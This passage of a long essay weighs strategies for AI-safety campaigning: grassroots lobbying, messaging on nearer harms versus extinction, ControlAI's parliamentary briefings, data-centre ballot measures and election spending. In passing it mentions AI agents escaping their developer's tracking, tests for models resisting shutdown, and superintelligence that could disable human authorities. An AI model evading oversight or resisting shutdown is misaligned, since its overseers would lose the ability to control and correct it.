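Critics say that this approach grows slowly and draws people who were already committed. The first complaint is hard to dismiss. If PauseAI US has groups in 25 states, half of all senators have no group in their state. The Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, so campaigners would have to win over senators from many states without a group. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026), who used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, says that the window for slowing AI is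 probably short and that grassroots work takes time.

PauseAI UK hopes to have 10,000 dedicated volunteers one day, or about 15 for each MP. It says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, the 300 or so people at its largest march, in February 2026, would become 10,000 in about three years. That estimate is generous, because about half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns on AI's existing harms, and marching takes much less commitment than lobbying an MP.

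Plenty of evidence also supports the second complaint. The advert for local leaders asked for knowledge of AI governance, which rules out most of the public. In April, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described the crowd at a San Francisco protest against the AI race as mostly male, nearly all white, and very earnest. Another group ran that protest, but the founder of PauseAI US spoke at it.

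Organisers reply that large numbers of loosely attached people are less useful than they seem. In the discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one PauseAI organiser calls such a following a "blob", whose members occasionally take a small action. The organiser argues that a blob gives legislators no evidence of deep commitment, and that its members drift away because they feel they are doing favours for something they aren't helping to build. The organiser adds that skilled political operators can more easily take over a blob and redirect it to another goal. The organiser would instead give members responsibility and a clear demand, much as Citizens' Climate Lobby has done with volunteers on climate change.

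They also say that training lets in people who would never have managed alone. A volunteer in Australia who works in IT spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, and then did badly in the first meeting. The aide said no constituent had ever raised AI with them. PauseAI's Australian chapter now gives newcomers sample emails and offers to send an experienced volunteer with them. One of its directors, a maths teacher with no political connections, has met with politicians several times, though he learned about the risk mainly from LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of it. He estimates that about half of those who join care much more about other complaints about AI than about extinction.

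That estimate is the best answer to the objection that only committed people turn up. It also means organisers have to get people who came about something else to talk to their legislators about extinction.

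## The case for starting from nearer harms than extinction

Other campaigners would let people take the complaints they already have straight to their legislators, whether about power bills, lost jobs, scams or chatbots that harm children. These campaigners would leave extinction for later or for specialists.

Some advocates of starting from nearer harms care about those harms for their own sake. Amba Kak, who co-directs AI Now, a research institute critical of the big technology companies, argues in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that AI has to matter to people as something that affects their material lives. Others worry about extinction themselves but think a campaign that opens with it will lose most of its audience.

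### Votes against money

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, makes the second group's case at length. It argues that AI companies lobby against a safeguard before anyone drafts it, while legislators debate it, and after it passes. Their money buys the most influence when few voters are watching. Once an issue can decide elections, a politician may lose more by siding with the companies than their donations are worth. Safeguards therefore need a public that would notice their repeal and punish the politicians responsible. The founder thinks warnings about extinction can't create that public, because extinction moves fewer people to act than any other harm.

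In the post, the public's job is to make the issue politically risky for legislators to ignore, and the experts' job is to write rules that work. Many rules for nearer harms, such as testing before release, incident reports and independent audits, would also help with the most advanced AI. The founder admits that this overlap is the least proven part of the argument.

The main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing a great deal of material about self-harm on social media, and her father campaigned for platforms to be held responsible for what they show children. The Act covers much more than self-harm material, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. Over half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament rejected the idea, which the founder attributes to cross-party support for protecting children.

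A former congressman who ran again in southern Virginia in 2026 had a similar impression of voters. He wrote in The New Republic that he had planned to say nothing about AI for his first few months and build trust by talking about the cost of living. But voters asked about AI at every event in his first week. Parents wanted to protect their children from addiction and self-harm, and their own ageing parents from scams. At one town hall a third of the questions were about AI, or over half counting those about data centres. He thinks that people in technology who talk only about extinction have made it harder to build a broad coalition. This is one candidate's memory of his own campaign, though he had less reason than most to exaggerate because he had expected the opposite.

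### Why extinction might put people off

The LessWrong post bases its psychology on *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The paper, two of whose four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, describes three barriers that can stop people from acting on a warning about extinction.

One reason is that people avoid thinking about their own death. The paper relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they respond by dismissing the reminder and clinging to what they already believe. If so, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention and then lose it. Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of the theory "inferential" because nobody has tested it in the context of AI. In addition, when about twenty laboratories repeated one of the theory's classic experiments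 in a project called Many Labs 4, they found no effect.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is another difficulty for the argument, because the paper counts it among the films that successfully raised public concern. The paper's explanation is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it implies that people will face a frightening message about mass death if the danger is familiar enough, which would make fear of death a smaller obstacle than unfamiliarity.

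People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years, but someone who expects it to add the same amount each time would guess tenfold. Forecasts in which AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within a few years can therefore sound absurd even to well-educated people. This matters most for arguments about speed. A campaigner who says that OpenAI lost track of its own agents in July isn't asking the listener to extrapolate.

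The remaining barrier is that people find it hard to connect extinction to their own lives, and they engage more with information when they can make that connection, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Parents can more easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. Google search data is consistent with this. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the first AI safety summit, then rose in August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot. The data ends in September 2025, before the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's resignation, so we can't tell from it whether those events had a similar effect.

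*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* attributes a different third barrier to the paper, that a story needs a victim to rescue and a role for the listener, whereas extinction leaves nobody to save and makes people feel powerless. The paper doesn't argue this. The difference matters because a campaign could address powerlessness without changing the subject, by giving people something useful to do, as ControlAI's contact tool tries to. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. That advice would apply equally to telling workers that AI is certain to take their jobs.

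An earlier experiment suggests that abstraction is at least part of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that vivid stories raised concern about AI risk, and recommends putting a human face on the danger. If so, more vivid writing might make extinction warnings more effective.

### What the message tests measured

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their idea on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times.

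Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, who put it fourth of six.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because it makes people choose between them, but it can't show how many people any message would move to act. One of the six themes would come last even if everyone were willing to act on all of them, or if nobody were willing to act on any. Respondents also only said what would move them, and nobody measured whether they signed petitions or made phone calls.

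Each theme also had only three messages. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the whole theme's average. Without it, the average rose to zero, meaning that people picked the other two as best about as often as worst. Better or worse writing could also have changed where existential risk ranked, though it probably would not have come first.

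Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, set out to measure action as well. Its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between public concern and participation. The lab planned to show different people different harms, ask what they intended to do, then see whether they signed a petition or joined a campaign group. It warned funders that messages that work in a survey may not work outside one.

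The British trial took place in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, with 3,467 adults whom the lab assigned at random. The lab had also registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. On an index of willingness to act, the harms that the post mentions scored as follows:

| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
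| Lost jobs | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index seems to score each harm relative to the strongest one, which is set at 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people would act on it, and the actual gap in willingness to act could be large or small.

More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. That share is encouraging, and signing was the only political action recorded in any of these tests on AI. But the post gives only an overall figure, and the argument depends on whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than people who had read about the environment. Signing a petition at the end of a survey also takes much less effort than phoning a legislator.

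In the trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was happening now and when it fell on others they felt responsible for. Higher power bills for a data centre that somebody else profits from are already arriving, and they could easily make people angry.

Extinction came last in both the American and British tests, but jobs came first in the United States and well behind the environment in Britain. The American test had no message about the environment or power bills, so it left out what may be the strongest theme. Focus groups by the same researchers suggest a reason to be wary of jobs as a theme. People cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but usually thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw it as a political issue. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, found evidence for the environmental theme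 in an online experiment. Negative messages about AI's energy use increased support for regulation, though this too was stated support.

In a trial reported in *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion to show adverts for local climate events to over 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. Some adverts urgently told people to come and others politely invited them. People had said they would respond better to the polite adverts, but more people engaged with the urgent ones. People may be no better at predicting how they would respond to a message about extinction.

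An AI campaign could run the same sort of trial cheaply. It could show similar people ads that open with either extinction or power bills, send both groups to the same tool for contacting legislators, and count the messages sent. If 10,000 people from each group reached the tool, and 200 from one group wrote but only 100 from the other, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The campaign could then check which senders were still writing six months later.

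### What people did about data centres

The best evidence of action comes from campaigns against data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that by spring 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 states were opposing them, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Officials had to move some town hall meetings outdoors because so many people came. The post compares PauseAI's London march of about 300 people with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, where over 1,800 people signed and the developer's project did not go ahead.

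In November many of these groups took the question to a vote. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures in 10 states, all decided, and voters chose new limits in 40. Other tallies run to 47, probably because they differ on whether to count several questions in one town separately. In all these tallies, the industry won only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where the measure would only have required public hearings on large projects. A widely repeated early figure, that 33 of 45 measures had passed, came from an incomplete count. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave it on the morning after the election, when another six measures looked likely to pass and five places had reported nothing.

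About 77 percent of voters backed restrictions on data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. One campaign group estimated that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. According to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026), voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta. Legislators elsewhere have presumably noticed these results.

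People mostly acted because of their bills and neighbourhoods. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time. In Trenton, Ohio, Barry Blankenship started a group after developers proposed two projects near his home. Residents of several Ohio towns said they were already making hard choices about money and feared what they would have to cut next, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

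These campaigns are strong evidence that people without expertise will organise against something connected with AI, but weaker evidence about how to word a message to Congress. A town that bans a data centre gets a result within months from a council whose members live nearby, while a constituent who writes about superintelligence asks one of 535 legislators to help pass a law that might also need other countries to cooperate. A campaign about extinction would probably struggle to match the turnout even if people feared extinction just as much. Voting on a measure also takes little extra effort for somebody already filling in a ballot, although collecting the signatures to put it there takes a lot.

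Towns with a measure on the ballot were also more hostile to data centres than average. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Ohio adults in an October poll opposed data centres in their communities, while several Ohio towns voted for limits by nearly four to one. Part of that gap must come from the difference between a poll and a vote, but places facing a project also had more reason to organise.

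The post's comparison with PauseAI's march is unfair too, because travelling to London to march takes far more effort than signing a petition. ControlAI's 30,000 senders are a better match for the 1,800 people who signed. But those senders come from two countries with about 400 million people between them, while 1,800 signatures would be nearly one in ten residents of a town of 20,000.

### Whether the support carries over

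Advocates who lead with extinction mostly accept that campaigning on electricity bills mobilizes more people. They doubt that those people will go on to demand limits on frontier AI, and ControlAI in particular expects a vague dislike of AI to produce only half measures.

Much of the anger about data centres could fade without any change in how companies develop AI. National Law Review advises developers that projects may be more likely to win approval if they pay for their own infrastructure or generate their own power. The White House has already asked operators, utilities and governors to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge". If voters came to believe that data centres would not raise their bills, they might drop their objections even if companies used the centres to train more dangerous models.

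Some leaders of these campaigns say that AI is not their target. Angela Huffman, who organised against a proposed site in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told WOWO that she doesn't oppose AI or development in general. She objected to tax breaks and the public's limited say. Nearly 77 percent of the town's voters supported a ban, but they can't all be counted as potential supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill.

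The votes may slow frontier AI a little by making computing power harder to get. But many of the measures cap size, often at 25 megawatts, or impose pauses of a few months. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and WVXU expects most Ohio projects already under way to continue. Companies can also build in places that want the investment.

Politicians are already trying to connect the issues. The day after the midterms, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat in the House, called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports her call and notes that voters had been reacting to bills and noise as well as to AI. An NBC exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress,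 but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many had AI itself in mind.

Earlier local campaigns offer limited encouragement. Campaigns against facial recognition won bans in several American cities, but Social Change Lab's director wrote in a 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence that local victories over AI had not yet combined into a movement like the one on climate. The Online Safety Act is a better precedent for a narrow complaint leading to a broad law. But it widened from one kind of harmful content to others on the same platforms, which is a smaller step than from chatbots that befriend children to limits on training superintelligence.

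Trippenbach and colleagues call their own route from nearer harms to frontier rules "contingent". They warn that it could stall at age limits for chatbots, and say campaigners would have to present each harm as evidence that AI as a whole needs governing. A constituent could do this by asking for a law that covers both kinds of risk, such as a requirement to test, before release, how models treat distressed teenagers and whether they resist shutdown. The same proposal can also threaten both causes, so when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a freeze on state AI laws, it protected child-safety laws as well as frontier rules.

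### Where warnings of extinction have worked

Arguments about extinction have persuaded some legislators. More than 100 British parliamentarians back ControlAI's campaign, and the Sanders and Casar bill is explicitly about superintelligence. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts the British result and supports continuing that work. But ControlAI's staff won much of this support in private meetings, where they had time to explain their argument, so the result doesn't show that opening with extinction would get a stranger to write to an MP.

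The extinction argument seems to persuade newcomers too, given enough time. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys from a March 2026 event at Harvard that included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. This is some evidence against the claim that people dismiss reminders of death, but everyone there had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The surveys also measured only opinions that day, not what people did later.

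Noah Wilson ran a much smaller pilot, in which about 100 people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent more supportive of federal regulation. These figures probably overstate the effect, because people asked whether something has just changed their mind may say yes out of politeness.

The largest experiments on extinction messages provide evidence against a different objection, that talk of doomsday distracts people from harms that AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, and others described present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants were more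 worried about present harms throughout, as Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* also reports. The experiments measured concern, so they don't show which headlines would get more people to contact a legislator. But they suggest that a campaign about power bills or children could mention extinction without making its supporters care less about either issue.

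The Virginia candidate did roughly that. He criticised the narrow focus on extinction, but his list of what voters want from Congress began with stopping companies from building machines that risk human extinction. He had also met voters who brought up extinction themselves. One was a 73-year-old watermelon grower who, in a conversation about the cost of fertiliser and diesel, asked about "rogue bots" that might kill everyone.

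## The case for relying on experts and private briefings

Some people who take extinction risk seriously would rather not recruit the public. They think a few specialists briefing legislators in private will achieve more than thousands of constituents, with less risk of a backlash. Most of the evidence for this view comes from ControlAI, which runs the largest public campaign but has won most of its British support through briefings by its staff.

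### Why public pressure might lead to worse law

Leicht states this view most clearly in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. In September 2025, he wrote that AI safety advocates had won few policy fights and were turning to the public, hoping that organised voters would force legislators to act. He expected them to lose control of any movement they started. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he also thinks the issue is poorly suited to a broad coalition, because crude slogans would take over and the coalition would end up demanding misguided or unworkable measures.

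A form message can't help a legislator work out the details of a ban, because the office records it only as for or against. The British bill that ControlAI drafted in 2026, for example, defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can get round or disable the human authorities responsible, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition avoids an argument about what counts as human-level intelligence, but nobody can be sure that a system meets it until somebody has built the system. The bill, like the one from Sanders and Casar, therefore also has to restrict "precursors", and a careless list of them could cover a lot of harmless software.

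Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is often cited as a warning against legislating in a hurry. Parliament rushed it through after a series of dog attacks, and the courts then had to work out which dogs counted as pit bulls.

Leicht told a commenter that democratic engagement with AI is clearly important, and that he opposes only strategic attempts to build it. He thinks that if opponents can show that a funded group wrote the messages and paid for the adverts, they can dismiss the people who would have written anyway. ControlAI is open to that charge because it drafts messages and pays video makers, though it does both in public.

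Some specialists believed that their own field had put people off. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), some people working in AI safety listed "pushing weird or extreme views" and calling for an unhelpful pause among the field's mistakes, but others complained that it was too insular or had ignored policy for too long.

### What ControlAI's briefings achieved

Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the British Parliament, began with no contacts there. She emailed parliamentarians cold, kept writing until they answered, and offered them a 45-minute briefing. She estimates in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their few staff had no time to study it, and several offices said that technology firms promoting AI's benefits often lobbied them.

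When she simply said AI could cause extinction, parliamentarians asked why they should believe her. So she first showed them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and let them read the list of scientists and company heads who had signed it. Then she explained how developers train AI systems and asked them to sign ControlAI's own statement. MPs and staffers had warned her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

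By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed over 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 attended by parliamentarians themselves and 14 by staff only. About 42 percent of the briefings were for MPs, 35 percent for members of the House of Lords, and the rest for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

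The success rate later rose to about one in two. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the forum evaluation mentioned earlier, lgonza and a co-author put it at 48.5 percent, counting only politicians who didn't support the campaign before the meeting. If that figure includes the early months, when one in three signed, around six in ten must have signed in the later meetings.

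García Martínez may have become more persuasive, but her job also became easier. She says that once 40 or 50 parliamentarians had signed, they began introducing her to colleagues, who could see that people they trusted had already taken the risk. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by July 2026 Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, was leading the effort in Parliament.

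The 48.5 percent rate would probably be lower among parliamentarians who never answered her emails. ControlAI had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, from a little over 160 meetings. The rate would account for only about 80 of them, so dozens of parliamentarians probably signed without a briefing having changed their minds.

ControlAI has tried the same method abroad with even fewer people. One staff member in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of over 90 offices in a similar period, with slightly more than one full-time employee.

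### How this compares with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared the British briefings with eight other campaigns in Britain. Two of them did not recruit national legislators: the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The table gives the evaluators' figures for the rest. The last column, which divides each campaign's yearly recruits by its staff working on Parliament, is a fresh calculation for every campaign except ControlAI.

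| Campaign | Main method | Legislators per year | Staff on Parliament | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Private briefings | 94 | about 3 | about 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | Constituent pressure | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | Public pressure, local referendums | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Open letters by MPs | 17 | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
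| Big Ask (climate law) | Mass letter-writing | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Network of MPs | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | Parliamentary groups, events | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

The evaluators conclude that briefings are among the most efficient ways to recruit parliamentarians. ControlAI did recruit them quickly, especially given that most had never considered the issue. But its lead per staff member over Zero Hour, which relied on pressure from constituents, depends on whether Zero Hour had one or two people doing this work.

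ControlAI's rate also depends on the starting date. The evaluators count from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September would cut the rate to about 75 a year, or 25 per staff member. The table also compares ControlAI's first year and a half with other campaigns' averages over periods of up to 40 years, and older campaigns have usually already signed up their easiest recruits.

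The campaigns also asked for different things. For the Big Ask, MPs added their names to a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. The evaluators class ControlAI's request as demanding, and MPs who sign anything about extinction do risk some ridicule. But in ControlAI's statement, signatories attribute the concern about extinction to scientists and company heads, and ask the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI. The statement doesn't mention a ban, and a Labour MP could sign it without disagreeing with Labour policy.

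The evaluators, who have ties to ControlAI, also admit they can't tell how many signatories would have reached the same view without a briefing.

### From signatures to law

A commenter on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* complained that its only evidence of ControlAI's effectiveness was signatures, and counted just 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time. By May, about 46 MPs had signed, or 7 percent of the House of Commons. García Martínez took roughly 17 months to give her first 140 briefings, about 59 of which were for MPs or their staff. At that pace, briefing all 650 MPs would take more than 15 years, although ControlAI could hire more people and doesn't need every MP.

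Since signing, supporters have also acted in Parliament. They raised superintelligence in two Lords debates in January 2026. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted an amendment with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. On 8 September, Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence.

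A week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). It had also rejected a kill switch (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP introduced it without government backing. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

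Experts also don't all give legislators the same message. In July 2026 Oxford academics told MPs that Britain can't rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). A Commons committee published similar conclusions the next day, though it must have written most of its report before the briefing. An MP worried about access might well want Britain to build more AI.

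### The backlash of September 2026

The alarm after Coxon's resignation provided evidence for both sides of this argument. The senior Democrat who told Solender that extreme predictions undermine a person's credibility also said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." But the same lawmaker wanted a select committee on AI so that their staff wouldn't have to spend time learning the subject. A lawmaker who would rather leave the issue to specialists may be more open to a briefing than to 500 phone calls.

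Several Republican senators thought the warnings were a bid for money. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said giant companies appeared to want the government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses asked him to regulate them because they didn't want competition. Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026).

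These senators were reacting to people who work in AI, not to constituents. Their suspicion is therefore a bigger problem for experts with ties to the industry than for voters, who aren't selling anything. Constituents may still get the same reaction if they quote the heads of AI companies in their emails. García Martínez met this suspicion from some British parliamentarians, who said company heads were hyping AI to attract investment. She answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares.

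In the longer term, Republicans may come to see AI existential risk as a Democratic cause. Most of the members of Congress who called for action that week were Democrats, though Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the issue is almost inevitably becoming one of left against right, and compares it with climate change. Any bill will need Republican votes in the Senate. A flood of messages supporting Bernie Sanders' ban could make it harder for Republicans to take an interest. Private briefings would let them ask questions without anyone watching.

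In Britain, García Martínez noticed little difference between the parties. A parliamentarian's background mattered more, such as whether they had studied computer science or had a child working in technology. A cause that depends on one party can lose much of its support when that party loses an election. The Conservative Environment Network once had over 130 MPs, but it had only 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election.

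In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that support for a ban is already bipartisan. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, signed an open letter calling for one. Miotti adds that ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. This makes a partisan split less certain, but neither Bannon nor Rice has a vote in Congress.

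### People who reject the warnings

People who think the extinction risk is remote or imaginary consider briefings and mass contact equally misdirected. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They think restricting who can build advanced AI would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone else more vulnerable. Cruz's complaint about large companies is a cruder version of the same worry. Budd objects for a different reason. He thinks companies should put more engineering effort into safety but shouldn't slow down, because China isn't.

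If these critics are right about the risk, a successful campaign would do harm, however well its organisers ran it. Their view also limits what briefings can do, because an expert has to change a sceptical legislator's mind. Voters can influence a legislator who thinks they are wrong but still wants their votes.

### Why experts might need voters

García Martínez doesn't treat briefings as a substitute for public pressure. She says that as more constituents used ControlAI's email tool, the issue became more salient to MPs and they found it easier to engage. The evaluators attribute very few signatures to the emails alone, so the emails may have mainly helped her get meetings. By contrast, the member of Congress in Pittsburgh already had an expert aide urging action, but wanted to see that constituents cared.

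*Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK* points out that some political acts, such as voting or going to a protest, can't be delegated to specialists. Asking for a meeting as a constituent is another.

The argument for involving voters also rests on the industry's resources. lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings about AI between the industry and British ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and ControlAI was concentrating on backbenchers, but ministers decide whether a bill like Sobel's gets time in Parliament. In Washington, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count that García Martínez quotes, though many must have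 worked on other subjects.

Election spending was much more even. The industry spends mainly through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which used Federal Election Commission records, reports that the network had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. On the other side, Public First Action, which wants more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

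UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* relays CNBC's count of reported spending on congressional races by 20 October. Leading the Future's network had spent about $34 million, and groups that want stronger safeguards about $39 million.

The best-known contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written AI safety rules, and he lost by four points. He blamed AI "oligarchs", but a committee backed by Anthropic had spent about $15 million supporting him.

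The industry's money also achieved less in November than its backers had hoped. Most of the candidates it supported in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. TechCrunch found mixed results for the safeguards groups too (cited in UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). The Intercept found that the two largest networks, one on each side, had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races (cited in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

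People who want tougher rules can match the industry's election spending only with help from an AI company. Anthropic wants stricter regulation than OpenAI does, but it is also building the technology that ControlAI wants to ban, and its funding could end if a ban came close to passing.

Neither side's adverts said much about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one advert that quoted Trump's praise of a Republican and another that praised a Democrat for standing up to drug companies. Perhaps the industry's strategists doubted they could win a public argument about AI. If so, campaigners who raise the issue only in private meetings would be giving up voters, the audience most likely to agree with them. Transformer also argues that the AI safety field may fail unless it attracts a wider range of people.

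## How much time people will give, and what lowers the cost

Most people who agree with a campaign do nothing to help it. About 98 percent of ControlAI's subscribers ignore any given request to contact a lawmaker, even though its contact tool takes only a few minutes to use. Economists and political scientists have studied why people who agree don't act for decades, mostly by looking at trade unions and elections.

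### Why agreeing isn't enough

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why people don't contribute to a shared goal in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A law against superintelligence would protect everybody, including people who never wrote to a legislator. Each person therefore does best by letting others write. If everyone reasons this way, nobody writes, even though they would all be better off if they all did. Olson thought this collective action problem was worse in larger groups, where one person's contribution makes no visible difference and nobody notices who didn't contribute.

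Small groups with a lot at stake find it easier to lobby. A large AI company might gain or lose billions of dollars from one law, so paying a lobbyist is worthwhile even if its rivals contribute nothing. A voter who gives up an afternoon to contact a legislator gets the same protection as a neighbour who doesn't. This may explain the industry's hundreds of lobbyists better than any difference in how strongly the two sides feel.

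Olson's remedy was to offer contributors something that other people can't have, as unions did with insurance and professional societies did with their journals. AI campaigns have little like this to offer except company. A PauseAI group held a workshop in an Arizona library for people to contact their representatives together, and some may have gone as much for the company as for the calls.

The theory also has a problem, because it predicts too little. Millions of people vote and write letters when their own contribution makes almost no difference. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, tried to account for this. They began with the complaint that voting usually costs more than a person can expect to get back from it, and added a term for the satisfaction of having done it. On their account, adapted here to contacting a legislator, a person acts if

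p × B + D > C

where p is the chance that this one act decides the outcome, B is the benefit of getting that outcome, D is the satisfaction of acting, and C is the cost.

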